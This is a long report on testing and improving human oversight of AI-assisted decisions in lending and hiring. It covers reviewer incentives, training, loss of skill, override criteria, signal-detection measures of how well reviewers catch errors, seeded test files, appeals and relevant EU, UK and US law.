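None of this will help much if reviewers' pay discourages them from disagreeing with the system. A bonus for low default rates discourages them from approving loans the system advises against, and a bonus for speed discourages phone calls. In Poland, job centres with better results received extra money that they could share among staff, which encouraged them to help people who were likely to find work anyway. A bank could instead reward reviewers for checking files accurately, whether they approve or refuse the application.

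### What training can achieve

The AI Act will require deployers to use trained overseers, but it leaves most of what the training covers up to the deployers. A general course on how AI works is easy to buy but probably teaches a lending officer little that she can use on a file. She needs to learn how to check the original information where her own system is known to be weak. She also needs to practise overriding and escalating on real past files, including some where the system was right, and then find out whether she judged them correctly.

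The best test of general AI training comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT as well as ordinary medical sources. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

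Physicians who received the unaltered advice scored 85% on average on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some wrong advice scored 73%. The 73% average includes three cases with no planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the wrong advice lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 23 percentage points. The physicians were free to ignore the advice, and they had recently learned to be critical of it.

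The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. It cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. An untrained group might have done much worse. The trial was also small, and half of the recommendations in the group with errors were wrong, which is very different from what a lender sees day to day.

Practice on cases where errors are common may help more, as short bursts of frequent targets did in the search experiments. The evidence for training aimed at prejudice is weaker, since taking an implicit-association test first had only a small and uncertain effect on biased hiring choices. A lender that buys a course should test it by comparing its officers' decisions on past files before and after the course, preferably with some officers taking it later than others.

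### Loss of skill

Skills gained in training also fade if people stop using them. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some examinations were still done without AI, so the researchers compared the doctors' unaided results in the three months before AI was introduced with those in the three months after.

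Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, so the drop was not due to beginners failing to learn the skill.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the decline. The patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find, though the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The centres also did more examinations in the later period (1,382, including those with AI), so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have paid less attention when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

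Nobody appears to have published a comparable before-and-after measurement for loan officers or recruiters. The survey of financial firms measured only worry about "collective forgetting", and Dell'Acqua's experiment measured reliance on AI rather than loss of skill. Spotting an adenoma depends on quick visual recognition, while assessing a loan involves reading documents and asking questions. Loan officers might lose these skills more slowly, but the bank would be less likely to notice the loss.

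Regular unaided practice is the obvious remedy. Since 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. An officer could likewise assess a few files without seeing a score or summary. The bank should then show her the system's recommendation before the decision goes out, and have her look at the file again if her assessment differs. This gives her feedback and helps protect the applicant from her mistakes.

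Unaided practice takes time. Suppose an unaided assessment takes 20 minutes, as it did before the bank had the system, and a normal review takes six. An officer who handles 60 files a day and does one in 20 unaided needs another 42 minutes a day. A lender whose officers review all 2,000 daily applications would need about four people in addition to the 34 it already has. If they review only the 300 in the middle band, the extra work takes a little over half of one person's day.

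The figure of one file in 20 is a guess, because no one has established how much practice keeps an officer competent. Practice at that rate also can't teach the skill to recruits, who may need several months of ordinary assessments before they see any scores.

### Written criteria for overrides

Reviewers can also have too much freedom. Before 2014, Polish job centres had wide discretion over whom to help, and critics said they favoured people with better skills. The profiling system was partly a response to this, but its manual let personal impressions back in by allowing counsellors to change someone's group if they sensed a "discrepancy" between the person's attitude and answers. A counsellor who disliked someone's manner could easily call it a discrepancy.

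A bank can reduce this risk by stating which grounds justify an override and what evidence each one needs. The Italian and German professionals in the European Commission's experiment wanted clearer guidance of this kind. For the lender, the criteria might look like this:

| Ground for an override | Example | Evidence on file |
|---|---|---|
| The system used a wrong or outdated fact | The phone company cancelled the debt | The company's letter or a note of the call |
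| The system lacked a relevant fact | The applicant starts a better-paid job next month | The signed contract |
| The case is outside what the system can assess | She has just moved from abroad and has no local credit record | Foreign bank statements |
| The recommendation seems to rest on an unlawful or irrelevant factor | Her postcode accounts for most of the low score | The list of factors, sent to a senior colleague |

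Neither "she seemed unreliable on the phone" nor "he seems like a decent man" would be enough to justify an override. The bail judges who outperformed the algorithm offer some support for this approach, because they used relevant facts that it lacked. But no experiment described here has tested whether written criteria reduce prejudice in overrides.

Criteria also leave room for prejudice. An officer can follow every rule and still phone creditors only for applicants she likes, so that each override is backed by good evidence but the overall pattern is unfair. The bank has to compare how often officers make enquiries, as well as how often they override, for different groups. The criteria should also cover data entry, since some Polish counsellors could change the result by choosing a different answer from the list.

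No list of grounds will anticipate every case, so an officer with a serious doubt that fits none of them should be able to record it under "other" and send the file to a second person. When several officers use "other" for the same reason, the bank probably needs to add a criterion or correct the system.

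## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

Reviewers have a fair chance of catching a wrong recommendation if they have enough time, clear criteria and protection when they override the AI in good faith. To find out whether they actually catch errors, a lender has to compare their decisions with the correct ones.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways to check human oversight. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that overseers have had training, know about automation bias and can stop the system. An empirical test has overseers do the task and measures whether they notice and override bad outputs. The checklist is cheap, but an organisation can pass it with oversight that doesn't work. The test takes expertise and money, and its result may not hold in another workplace. Langer and colleagues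 suggest adding a test when the checklist gives no clear answer. A lender should probably also test after a clean checklist, since an inattentive team with good paperwork would pass too.

### What the override rate hides

Reviewers can override about as many recommendations as the system gets wrong and still add more errors than they correct. Suppose a lender's reviewers check 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and override 40. If only 10 of those overrides correct a wrong recommendation and the other 30 overturn a right one, the reviewers miss 40 errors and add 30. The lender ends up with 70 errors, compared with 50 if it had used the system alone. A manager who knows that the system is wrong about 5% of the time might still find the 4% override rate reassuring.

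Two other teams could have the same override rate and very different results.

| Team | Wrong recommendations overridden (of 50) | Right recommendations overridden (of 950) | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team above | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| A team that checks the facts well | 35 | 5 | 20 |
| A team that picks 40 files at random | 2 | 38 | 86 |

A very low override rate, like the bank's 0.3% earlier, is ambiguous, and so is a high one. A high rate may mean that the system is poor. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, warns that a system needing frequent intervention should not be in use until its owner has fixed it. But a high rate may also come from overconfident reviewers, like the hiring managers who overruled a useful test. The checklist suggests tracking the error detection rate alongside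 the frequency of overrides, though the detection rate takes more work to obtain.

### Measures from signal detection theory

Psychologists developed *signal detection theory* to describe how people decide whether a faint signal, such as a quiet tone, is present. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to overseers, for whom the signal is an inaccuracy or unfairness in the system's output. They separate *sensitivity*, which is how well people detect errors, from *response bias*, which is how readily they report one given the evidence they perceive. A reviewer's response bias is usually towards agreeing with the system.

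| Measure | How to calculate it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (H) | Wrong recommendations overridden ÷ all wrong recommendations | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% |
| False-override rate (F) | Right recommendations overridden ÷ all right recommendations | 30 ÷ 950 = 3.2% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | Z(H) − Z(F) | −0.84 − (−1.86) = about 1.0 |
| Leaning towards agreement (c) | −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)] | −0.5 × (−0.84 − 1.86) = 1.35 |

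Z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(20%) is −0.84. Any spreadsheet can calculate it.

The theory assumes that each file gives the officer evidence that the recommendation is wrong. Wrong recommendations tend to give more of it than right ones, but the amounts overlap. If the amounts for right and wrong recommendations are drawn as two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between the peaks, in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the officer can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and when it is 1, the curves still overlap heavily. She overrides when the evidence passes her threshold, and c is how far that threshold lies from the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means she wants strong evidence before she disagrees.

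When errors are rare, it is sensible for reviewers to lean somewhat towards agreement, so a positive c is not a fault in itself. By the earlier calculation, an override here is justified only by evidence that is more than 19 times as likely when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right.

Separating the two measures helps a manager avoid the wrong remedy. Suppose she sees the 20% hit rate and tells the team to override more often, until they catch half the wrong recommendations. If their sensitivity stays the same, they will also overturn about 147 right ones, and total errors will rise to about 172. Telling them to override less would bring the total back towards 50, but no threshold would take it noticeably lower. The team needs better information or more skill to raise its sensitivity. With a d′ of 2, the best threshold would leave about 40 errors, and with a d′ of 3, about 21.

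The team could also do more good on files where more of the recommendations are wrong. With the same hit and false-override rates, it would reduce errors wherever more than about 14% are wrong. In the earlier example, one in five recommendations in the middle band of scores was wrong, so review would reduce errors there if the team did as well on close cases as on ordinary ones.

The total of 70 gives every error equal weight. If missing an error does more than three times as much harm as adding one, the review is worth having even in the original example. A lender has to choose the weighting before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick one that makes its process look good.

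A test that records only accuracy can miss a change in people's threshold, meaning how much evidence they need before they say yes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people in the UK word puzzles and asked whether a given theme was present among 16 words. Some saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, some had only tools for exploring the evidence, and some had no help. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to conclude that a theme was present, while those with only the exploration tools did not differ significantly from those without help. Knowing more about the task made people better at telling whether a theme was present, but it didn't prevent the shift in threshold. The experiment measured how people detected themes, not how they caught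 the AI's mistakes, so it doesn't show how far a lending officer would lean towards agreeing with an AI. It does give lenders a reason to compare both accuracy and threshold when they try out a new screen.

### How many wrong recommendations a test needs

The hit rate of 20% is based on only 50 wrong recommendations. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%, so the team might be catching anywhere from one error in nine to one in three. The false-override rate is more precise, with an interval of 2.2% to 4.5%, because it is based on 950 cases.

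To estimate a hit rate near 20% to within five percentage points either way, the lender needs about 250 wrong recommendations. Finding that many at an error rate of 5% means establishing the right answer in about 5,000 real cases. A large improvement takes fewer cases to detect than a small one. If a new screen raised the hit rate from 20% to 40%, a comparison of about 80 wrong recommendations before the change with 80 after it would have roughly an 80% chance of showing the difference.

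The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example of the share of decision logs to sample. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a 10% sample of 1,000 cases would include only about five wrong recommendations, which is far too few. At a lender with 2,000 applications a day, a 10% sample would include about 200 wrong recommendations in 20 working days. It is better to decide how many wrong recommendations the test needs before calculating the sample size.

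In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the UK regulator ICO expects the test plan to state the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. Writing these down beforehand also addresses Langer, Lazar and Baum's concern that an organisation can justify almost any oversight arrangement in hindsight.

### Seeding errors

Seeded errors let the lender test reviewers without waiting for the system to go wrong, and the lender knows the right answer from the start. A senior underwriter can take a closed file whose correct decision is clear and plant one error in it. She might add a default for a phone bill, put the phone company's cancellation letter among the documents, and attach a recommendation to refuse. The file then goes into an officer's queue like any other. The lender has to make sure that no letter goes out and nothing reaches a credit agency, and it needs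 a colleague to answer as the phone company if the officer tries to contact it.

The queue should also contain altered files with correct recommendations. Otherwise, an officer who suspects that a file has been altered can conclude that its recommendation is wrong. These files also show how often she overturns correct recommendations.

Past complaints are the best source of errors to plant in test cases, because they show how the system has failed. A good set would include a misread payslip, a stranger's debt listed as the applicant's, and a summary that leaves out an important letter. It should include errors that help the applicant as well as errors that hurt them.

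Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, show why the direction of an error matters. They asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to reconsider a student's mark of 5 out of 10. Each teacher saw one exercise with every answer already labelled correct or incorrect, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. Some believed that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an algorithm had. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from the algorithm gave corrected marks an estimated 22% further from the fair one than those who thought it came from a colleague. When it was too generous, the source made no significant difference. The students were hypothetical and marking differs from lending, but a lender that tested its reviewers only with wrong approvals could easily miss a weakness that affects wrong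 refusals.

Seeded errors should be rare enough not to change how officers work. Suppose ten officers together review 600 files a day, and the lender plants three files with wrong recommendations and three matching files with correct ones. At six minutes each, the six files add 36 minutes of reviewing a day. The lender collects 60 seeded errors every 20 working days, so it reaches the 250 it needs in about four months. Planting an error in every fifth file would be faster, but officers would learn to expect errors and might review differently.

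A seeded test covers only the errors its designers thought of. It also overstates reviewers' performance if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones. The lender therefore also needs to check ordinary cases.

### A blind second review

For the second review, an experienced underwriter decides a sample of real cases without seeing the system's recommendation or the first officer's decision. If the two disagree, a third person examines the file and any facts missing from it. The sample has to include cases where the first officer agreed with the system, because those contain the system's errors that she missed.

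In the 1,000-case example, the second reviewer might read all 40 overrides and a random 200 of the 960 confirmed recommendations. If eight of the 200 were wrong, the lender could estimate that the team had missed about 38 errors altogether, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 74. The second reviewer would read 240 cases instead of 1,000, but the result would be less precise.

Second reviewers make mistakes too. If both people rely on the same incomplete file, they will wrongly agree that the woman with the cancelled phone bill has defaulted, and the hit rate will look better than it is. The underwriter should therefore contact creditors or applicants for a small part of the sample, even when the file looks complete. The EDPS recommends recording how often overseers agree, but agreement between two people who saw the same misleading information is weak evidence that they were right.

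### Comparing reviewers with the system alone

Once the lender knows the right answers, it can count the errors it would have made by following every recommendation and compare them with the errors made under human oversight. In the example, the system alone would have made 50 errors, compared with 70 under oversight. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that researchers at a 2025 seminar proposed this comparison.

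Gaube and colleagues describe a more demanding standard, synergy, in which people and the system together do better than either would alone. To test for it, the lender also needs to know how officers do with no recommendation, which the unaided practice files can show. If officers working alone would have made 90 errors, using the system has reduced their errors, but the system alone would still have made fewer than the two together.

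The lender then has to improve the review, limit it to cases where reviewers improve decisions, or stop it and provide the safeguards for automated decisions. Keeping a review that adds errors is hard to defend, even if it makes the process look more humane.

Human review can increase errors by a larger proportion when the system is more accurate. Suppose an update halves the system's errors, from 50 in 1,000 to 25, while the reviewers' hit and false-override rates stay the same. The reviewers now correct five errors and add about 31, which leaves 51. Their review now doubles the number of errors, compared with a 40% increase before the update.

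Reviewers' rates may not stay the same either, since a new version of the system can make different kinds of mistakes. The EDPS checklist calls for reviewing the oversight procedure whenever the system changes, because new logic can make reviewers' earlier training obsolete. Langer, Lazar and Baum do not say how often to repeat a full test. A reasonable rule would be to run a short seeded test after any change to the model, the threshold or the screen, and a full one every year or when many of the reviewers are new. The lender should keep some test files in reserve so it can compare results without giving the same officer the same file twice.

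### Results by group

An average hit rate can hide differences in how well reviewers protect different groups of applicants. Suppose that 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations concern people born in the country and 20 concern people born abroad. If reviewers catch eight of the errors about people born in the country and two of those about people born abroad, the hit rates are 27% and 10%. With so few cases, this difference could easily be due to chance, so the lender can't conclude either that reviewers are biased or that they are fair.

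The lender can answer the question faster by seeding errors. It gives two officers the same file with different applicant names, and repeats this with many files and officers. Since the facts are identical, a persistent difference in their decisions must come from how officers respond to the name.

The cause may be a difference in how much evidence people demand. In five studies of decisions about pay rises, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (*On Bias in Detecting Bias*, 2026) taught participants a rule for who deserved a rise and asked them to flag decisions that might be biased. Participants suspected discrimination more readily when a decision fitted familiar expectations about who suffers it, and when it harmed the employee. Both expectations and harm changed how much evidence people wanted before they flagged a decision, and harm had only a small effect on how well they could tell biased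 decisions from fair ones. A team that does well on the discrimination it expects may therefore need separate testing on kinds it doesn't expect. The lender should also compare false-override rates, because officers who overturn sound refusals only for applicants they sympathise with are treating people unequally too.

### When refused applicants' outcomes are missing

A lender eventually learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. If it judged reviewers by repayment, it would therefore see when an officer overrode the AI's refusal and the borrower defaulted, but not when she let a wrong refusal stand.

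A lender can identify errors of fact without knowing whether the borrower repaid, by asking what a careful underwriter would have decided with the information that was available or easy to get at the time. The refusal over the phone bill was wrong because the debt did not exist, whether or not the woman would have repaid £8,000. By the same standard, an approval is not wrong merely because the borrower defaulted. If 100 borrowers each have a 5% chance of defaulting, about five will default, and all 100 approvals may have been sound.

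This standard works less well for judgements about the future, where two careful underwriters can disagree about the same facts. Unfairness is even harder to test for because, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out, the tester must first choose a standard of what is unfair. Jakob and colleagues counted any pay decision that broke their rule as possible evidence of discrimination. A lender could use its written lending policy in the same way, but if the policy is unfair, a decision that follows it exactly can be unfair too.

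Barach's proposed re-scoring method offers another standard for bias by counting a decision as wrong if re-scoring changes the outcome. On US census data, checking the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% for a check based on group membership. The result is weaker than it sounds, because the method also defined who counted as harmed. The method also misses bias that works through factors nobody listed, and it would not detect a false default.

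To test forecasts, the lender can get some of the missing outcomes by approving a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise refuse. Suppose 150 refusals a day fall just below the threshold and it approves one in 30 of them. In 20 working days it would make 100 such loans. If 15 defaulted at a cost of £2,000 each, the experiment would cost £30,000 before counting the interest from the others. The lender would have to wait a year or more for the results, and would learn little from them about people far below the threshold. It should also exclude anyone who plainly can't afford the loan, because a default harms the borrower too. The retailer with 600 applicants could run a similar, cheaper test by interviewing a few randomly chosen people whom its tool had marked red.

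Two other sources are free but less reliable. If the system assigns files at random, the lender can compare strict officers with lenient ones, as the researchers did with bail judges. Credit records may also show how refused applicants handled loans from other lenders, but those who found another lender were probably better risks than those who didn't.

### Whether secret tests are fair to staff

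An employer that seeds errors into officers' caseloads deceives them about which cases are real. The argument for secrecy is that officers read more carefully when they know a file is a test, so an open test would show their best work rather than their usual work. But officers may see hidden tests as traps and start overriding sound recommendations to be safe, which would harm real applicants.

The lender can keep most of the benefit by announcing the programme and concealing only which files are tests. Before it starts, officers should know roughly how many test files to expect, who will see the results and what managers may use them for. The EDPS supports regularly planting anomalies to keep operators alert, but only if this does not harm their performance or affect individuals. The ICO lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to make sure a reviewer's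 input is meaningful.

Using the results to discipline individuals would also be unfair because one officer's monthly results depend heavily on chance. An officer who sees six seeded errors a month and catches half of them on average will miss at least five in about one month out of nine. In a team of ten equally good officers, about one would look negligent each month through bad luck alone. The lender should judge the team's results first, and look at an individual's only over a much longer period and alongside other evidence, such as a log showing that she rarely opens the documents.

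Officers should learn the correct answer soon after each test, while they still remember the file, and be able to dispute it. Sometimes the officer will have noticed something that the test's designer missed. If she couldn't have detected the error from what she could see or ask, her miss is evidence of a problem with the screen, and the lender shouldn't count it against her.

### What to log for each case

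The ICO asks for a log of overrides and the reasons for them, but the lender can't calculate a hit rate from that log alone. In the example, it would contain 40 of the 1,000 cases and none of the errors that reviewers missed. The toolkit also asks for a record of reviewers' decisions and what they considered, and the lender needs that record for confirmed cases as well.

| What to record | What it is for |
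|---|---|
| The recommendation, score and summary exactly as the reviewer saw them, and the system version | Establishes what she was judging, even after an update |
| Her provisional view, if the screen asks for one first | Shows whether the recommendation changed her mind |
| The documents she opened, the time she took and any questions she asked | Distinguishes evidence she misjudged from evidence she never saw |
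| Her decision, the document she relied on and the ground for any override | Gives the number of overrides and lets someone else assess them |
| Any escalation or later reversal, and who made it | Shows whether her decision stood |
| The right answer, who established it, how and when | Makes it possible to calculate the hit and false-override rates |
| A marker for test files, hidden from the reviewer | Keeps test results apart from real decisions |
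| The applicant's group, where the law allows, in a separate store | Allows comparisons without showing the reviewer irrelevant personal data |

The right answer will be blank for most cases, because the lender establishes it only for the samples. The lender must also decide in advance how to count a file that an officer escalates. It seems sensible to count it as a hit for the process if the wrong recommendation is overturned, and to report escalations separately so that they don't inflate the officer's own hit rate. The same log can provide the evidence of review that Colorado expects.

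### From results to repairs

A low hit rate can have several causes. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the relevant information may be unavailable, or the reviewer may not notice it or may misinterpret it. She may also understand the problem but be unable to act, or have no workable action to take. Reading a few dozen missed cases alongside the log will usually show which cause is most common.

Each cause in the table is only the first to investigate, since different problems can produce the same numbers. After fixing a problem, the lender should repeat the test to see whether the result has changed.

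| Pattern in the results | Likely cause | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Few hits and few false overrides, but officers catch the same errors when they see no recommendation | They lean too far towards agreement, through habit or fear of blame | Ask for their view before showing the recommendation, and make agreeing and disagreeing equally easy |
| Few hits and many false overrides | They can't tell right from wrong recommendations, often because they are second-guessing the score with the same data | Give them source documents and facts the system lacks, then practice with feedback |
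| Many hits, but more errors than the system alone | They override too readily for how rare errors are | Require specific evidence for an override, or send them only cases where errors are common |
| Officers catch false facts but miss omissions | They are reading the summary instead of the file | Replace the summary with highlighted documents, or link each statement to its source |
| Officers catch wrong approvals but miss wrong refusals | They expect blame for defaults and none for refusing good borrowers | Examine wrong confirmations as closely as bad overrides |
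| Officers record the right view, but the wrong recommendation stands | They lack authority, or supervisors reverse them | Give their decisions effect, and review the supervisors' reversals |
| Hits fall when queues are long | Overload | Assign fewer files |
| Hits differ between groups on otherwise identical files | Officers demand different amounts of evidence | Apply the same written criteria and compare how often officers make enquiries for each group |
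| Officers catch seeded errors but miss real ones | The seeded errors are too obvious or too familiar | Build new ones from complaints and from errors that the second review found |
| Results worsen after an update | The system makes new kinds of mistakes, or so few that false overrides outweigh the hits | Retrain officers on the new mistakes and reconsider which cases they review |

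## Answering people who contest a decision

Even a careful team will miss some wrong refusals, and the applicant is often the first to know. The woman who was refused the £8,000 loan knew that the phone company had cancelled her bill. If her letter mentions a default and explains how to object, the bank can correct the mistake within days. If it says only that she "did not meet our criteria", she will probably assume that she earns too little and give up.

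### What a later review can repair

A review can turn a refusal into an approval, correct the record for next time and uncover a fault that affects other people, but it can't undo the delay. If the retailer with ten jobs reviews a rejection after six weeks, it will probably have filled all ten, and the best it can offer is an interview for the next vacancy.

A review also helps only people who know about the decision, understand it well enough to see what is wrong, and have the means to object. In the earlier example, a lender wrongly refused 55 applicants a day, and six of them contested successfully. Suppose 40 of the 55 learned they could object, 20 of those could tell from the letter what the mistake was, and six of those objected. A clearer letter would help more applicants identify the mistake, and a simpler form would lead more of them to object. Neither would help an applicant whose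 file an AI agent closed as "incomplete", because she may not realise she was refused.

### How many people contest, and how many win

Lenders and employers rarely publish figures on appeals, so the best ones come from American health insurance, where people made many of the decisions. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals and won, at least in part, 81.7% of those appeals. People with plans from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims, and insurers reversed the refusal in 44% of those appeals.

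People appealed only 11.7% of Medicare Advantage refusals, so the 81.7% success rate of those appeals can't be applied to all refusals. If every appeal reached the right answer, at least 9.6% of all refusals were wrong (11.7% × 81.7%) and at least 2.1% were right. Nobody examined the other 88.3%, so the share of wrong refusals could be anything from about 10% to about 98%.

The reversal rate is an unreliable measure of how often insurers wrongly deny claims, because it depends on who appeals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which raises the reversal rate above the error rate, but some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal. A reversal may also rest on a document that the insurer did not have the first time, in which case the first decision may have been reasonable. The same doubts apply to the 90% reversal rate that the plaintiffs in the nH Predict case allege.

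A 2013 US Federal Trade Commission study of credit reports shows that the success rate among people who dispute something can be far higher than the error rate among all consumers. Researchers helped 1,001 consumers review their reports, whether or not they suspected a mistake. Of these, 262 disputed something and 206 got a change, a success rate of 79%. Those 206 were 21% of everyone in the study, and only about 5% of participants had an error serious enough that correcting it moved them into a better risk category. A credit agency could not have worked out the 5% figure from the 262 disputes alone.

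A low reversal rate is no more informative, because the people who hear complaints may simply confirm the first decision. The lender still needs its random sample to estimate the error rate.

### What people are entitled to

The table sets out the main rights in the EU, the UK and the United States. An organisation can always offer more.

| Law | What the person can get | Time limit | Main restriction |
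|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22(3) | Human intervention, a chance to give her point of view, and a way to contest the decision | Usually one month | Covers solely automated significant decisions that rest on a contract or consent |
| EU: GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" | Usually one month | A court or regulator may weigh it against trade secrets |
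| EU: AI Act Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | None stated | Covers high-risk systems, and gives no right to a new decision |
| UK: Article 22C | Information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest | None in the Article itself | Covers solely automated significant decisions |
| US: federal credit law | The specific main reasons for a refusal, or notice of the right to ask for them | 30 days from a completed application | Gives no right to human review |
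| Colorado | An account of the system's role, further information, correction of wrong data, and human review | 30 days for the account, 15 for further information, 45 for the review | Review only "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

The protections in the first and fourth rows apply only when a decision counts as automated, so a lender has to settle first whether its decision does. Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. But it depends on the AI Act's classification of high-risk systems, so it will probably be of little practical use until those rules apply in December 2027.

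In California, according to Zweifel-Keegan, a business must either let people opt out of an automated decision beforehand or let them appeal to someone who can overturn it. The exceptions include tools that only assess whether an applicant can do the job, as long as they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate.

Colorado has the most detailed timetable. Staney reports that under the rules adopted in November 2026, a rejected person must receive an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days. If she asks for human review, the deployer must confirm the request within ten days and finish the review within 45. Assuming the 45 days run from her request, an applicant who asks on the day the explanation arrives could wait 75 days from the original decision. That wait is tolerable for a credit card, but it makes the review nearly useless to someone applying for a job that starts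 next month.

The Colorado General Assembly's Act lets people correct wrong facts but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". An applicant can therefore have a default recorded in error removed but can't demand a higher score, though a reviewer may decide in her favour. Lenders that send federal refusal notices don't need to send a second one if the first contains what Colorado requires. Deployers must keep the relevant records for at least three years.

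The retailer only has to review a rejected application if the applicant asks. If 2% of the people behind the 460 applications its manager rejected unread ask, that is about nine reviews. The words "commercially reasonable" could still become a large loophole, because the retailer might argue that it would cost too much to review all 460.

Under the adopted rules, AI also "may not assist" in the review. This is meant to guard against two risks: a second system could repeat the first one's mistake, or a fluent summary could lead the reviewer to accept it. Read literally, though, the ban would also rule out an assistant like the one that helped reviewers in the Los Angeles debt cases. The reviewer can presumably still look at the original score, because under the Act she is supposed to have enough information to understand it.

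The court order in xAI's lawsuit is still delaying enforcement, but it may not last long because, according to the National Law Review, the new Act dropped the main duties in dispute.

### Reasons that a person can use

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to dispute. The Court of Justice of the EU addressed this problem in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated check, judged her too risky. The dispute began when she asked how the agency had reached that result.

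The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The Court suggested that the agency could tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is the counterfactual explanation that some researchers recommend for reviewers.

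The agency also relied on trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company can't decide for itself whether trade secrets justify withholding information. It has to give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

American credit law has long had a similar rule against vague reasons. A lender may not just tell an applicant that she failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The first draft of Colorado's rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, also rejected a reference to "internal standards or policies", but treated "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough.

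In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on a later draft, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill gives the example of an applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" and can't tell what to look into. If she learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can check the record, ask why an earlier job didn't count, or question the requirement. Thornhill also distinguishes the factors behind a score from the institution's reasons for acting on it, and a person may need both.

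The British experiment with imagined credit decisions suggests that a list of the main facts the lender relied on, with their sources, would help an applicant more than an explanation of how the model works. The lender should also ask in its letter whether anything is missing, since people easily overlook omissions.

### A fresh review of a refused credit card

Suppose a man in the UK applies for a credit card with a £2,000 limit. The lender's system works out from his bank statements what he has left each month. It finds pay of £2,400, rent and bills of £1,550 and loan repayments of £700, which leaves £150. The lender requires £200, so the system refuses him without anyone looking at the file.

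His letter gives these figures and adds that the lender would have approved the card if his repayments had been £650 or less. He sees the problem at once, because he has no loan. The £700 goes into his savings account, at a bank that also makes loans. The letter links to a short form, where he explains this and uploads a savings statement.

**A different reviewer** takes the case. If an officer had confirmed the refusal, the lender should not ask her or anyone who reports to her to review it. Here no person made the first decision, so the lender chooses an officer who had no part in building the affordability rule. The law firm Ogletree notes that Colorado's August draft also stressed the independence of the review.

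She opens a file with the application, the bank statements, the credit record and his own evidence. She doesn't see the score or the system's calculation. The lender can't hide everything, since she knows that the system refused him and his objection mentions the £700. Even so, she finds the transfers arriving in his savings account, sees no loan on his credit record, and works out for herself that he has £850 left. She records "approve" and her reason.

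She opens the original result only after reaching her own, and then compares the two. The comparison protects both sides. If the system had picked up a second loan she had overlooked, she would find out now and could ask him about it. In this case, the comparison shows where the system went wrong.

If half of all contested refusals are wrong, as in the earlier example, she also has less reason to favour the system's decision than an officer reading ordinary files. By the earlier calculation, to justify overturning a refusal, evidence only has to be more likely when the refusal is wrong than when it is right.

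The reviewer's decision has to take effect without the agreement of the team that owns the model, or she has no real power to reverse a refusal. The lender issues the card and sends the applicant written reasons, explaining that it had mistaken his savings for loan repayments. If she had upheld the refusal, the letter would have had to answer the point he made. A standard paragraph saying that the lender has "carefully reconsidered" his application would not tell him whether anyone had read the savings statement.

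The lender then looks for similar cases. Suppose it finds 140 refusals from the past six months in which the system counted payments to the same bank as loan repayments, even though the applicant's credit record showed no loan there. Reviewing them at six minutes each takes 14 hours. If 60 should have been approved, one man's complaint has uncovered mistakes affecting 60 other people. The lender should write to them without waiting for them to ask, and correct the rule before the system wrongly refuses anyone else.

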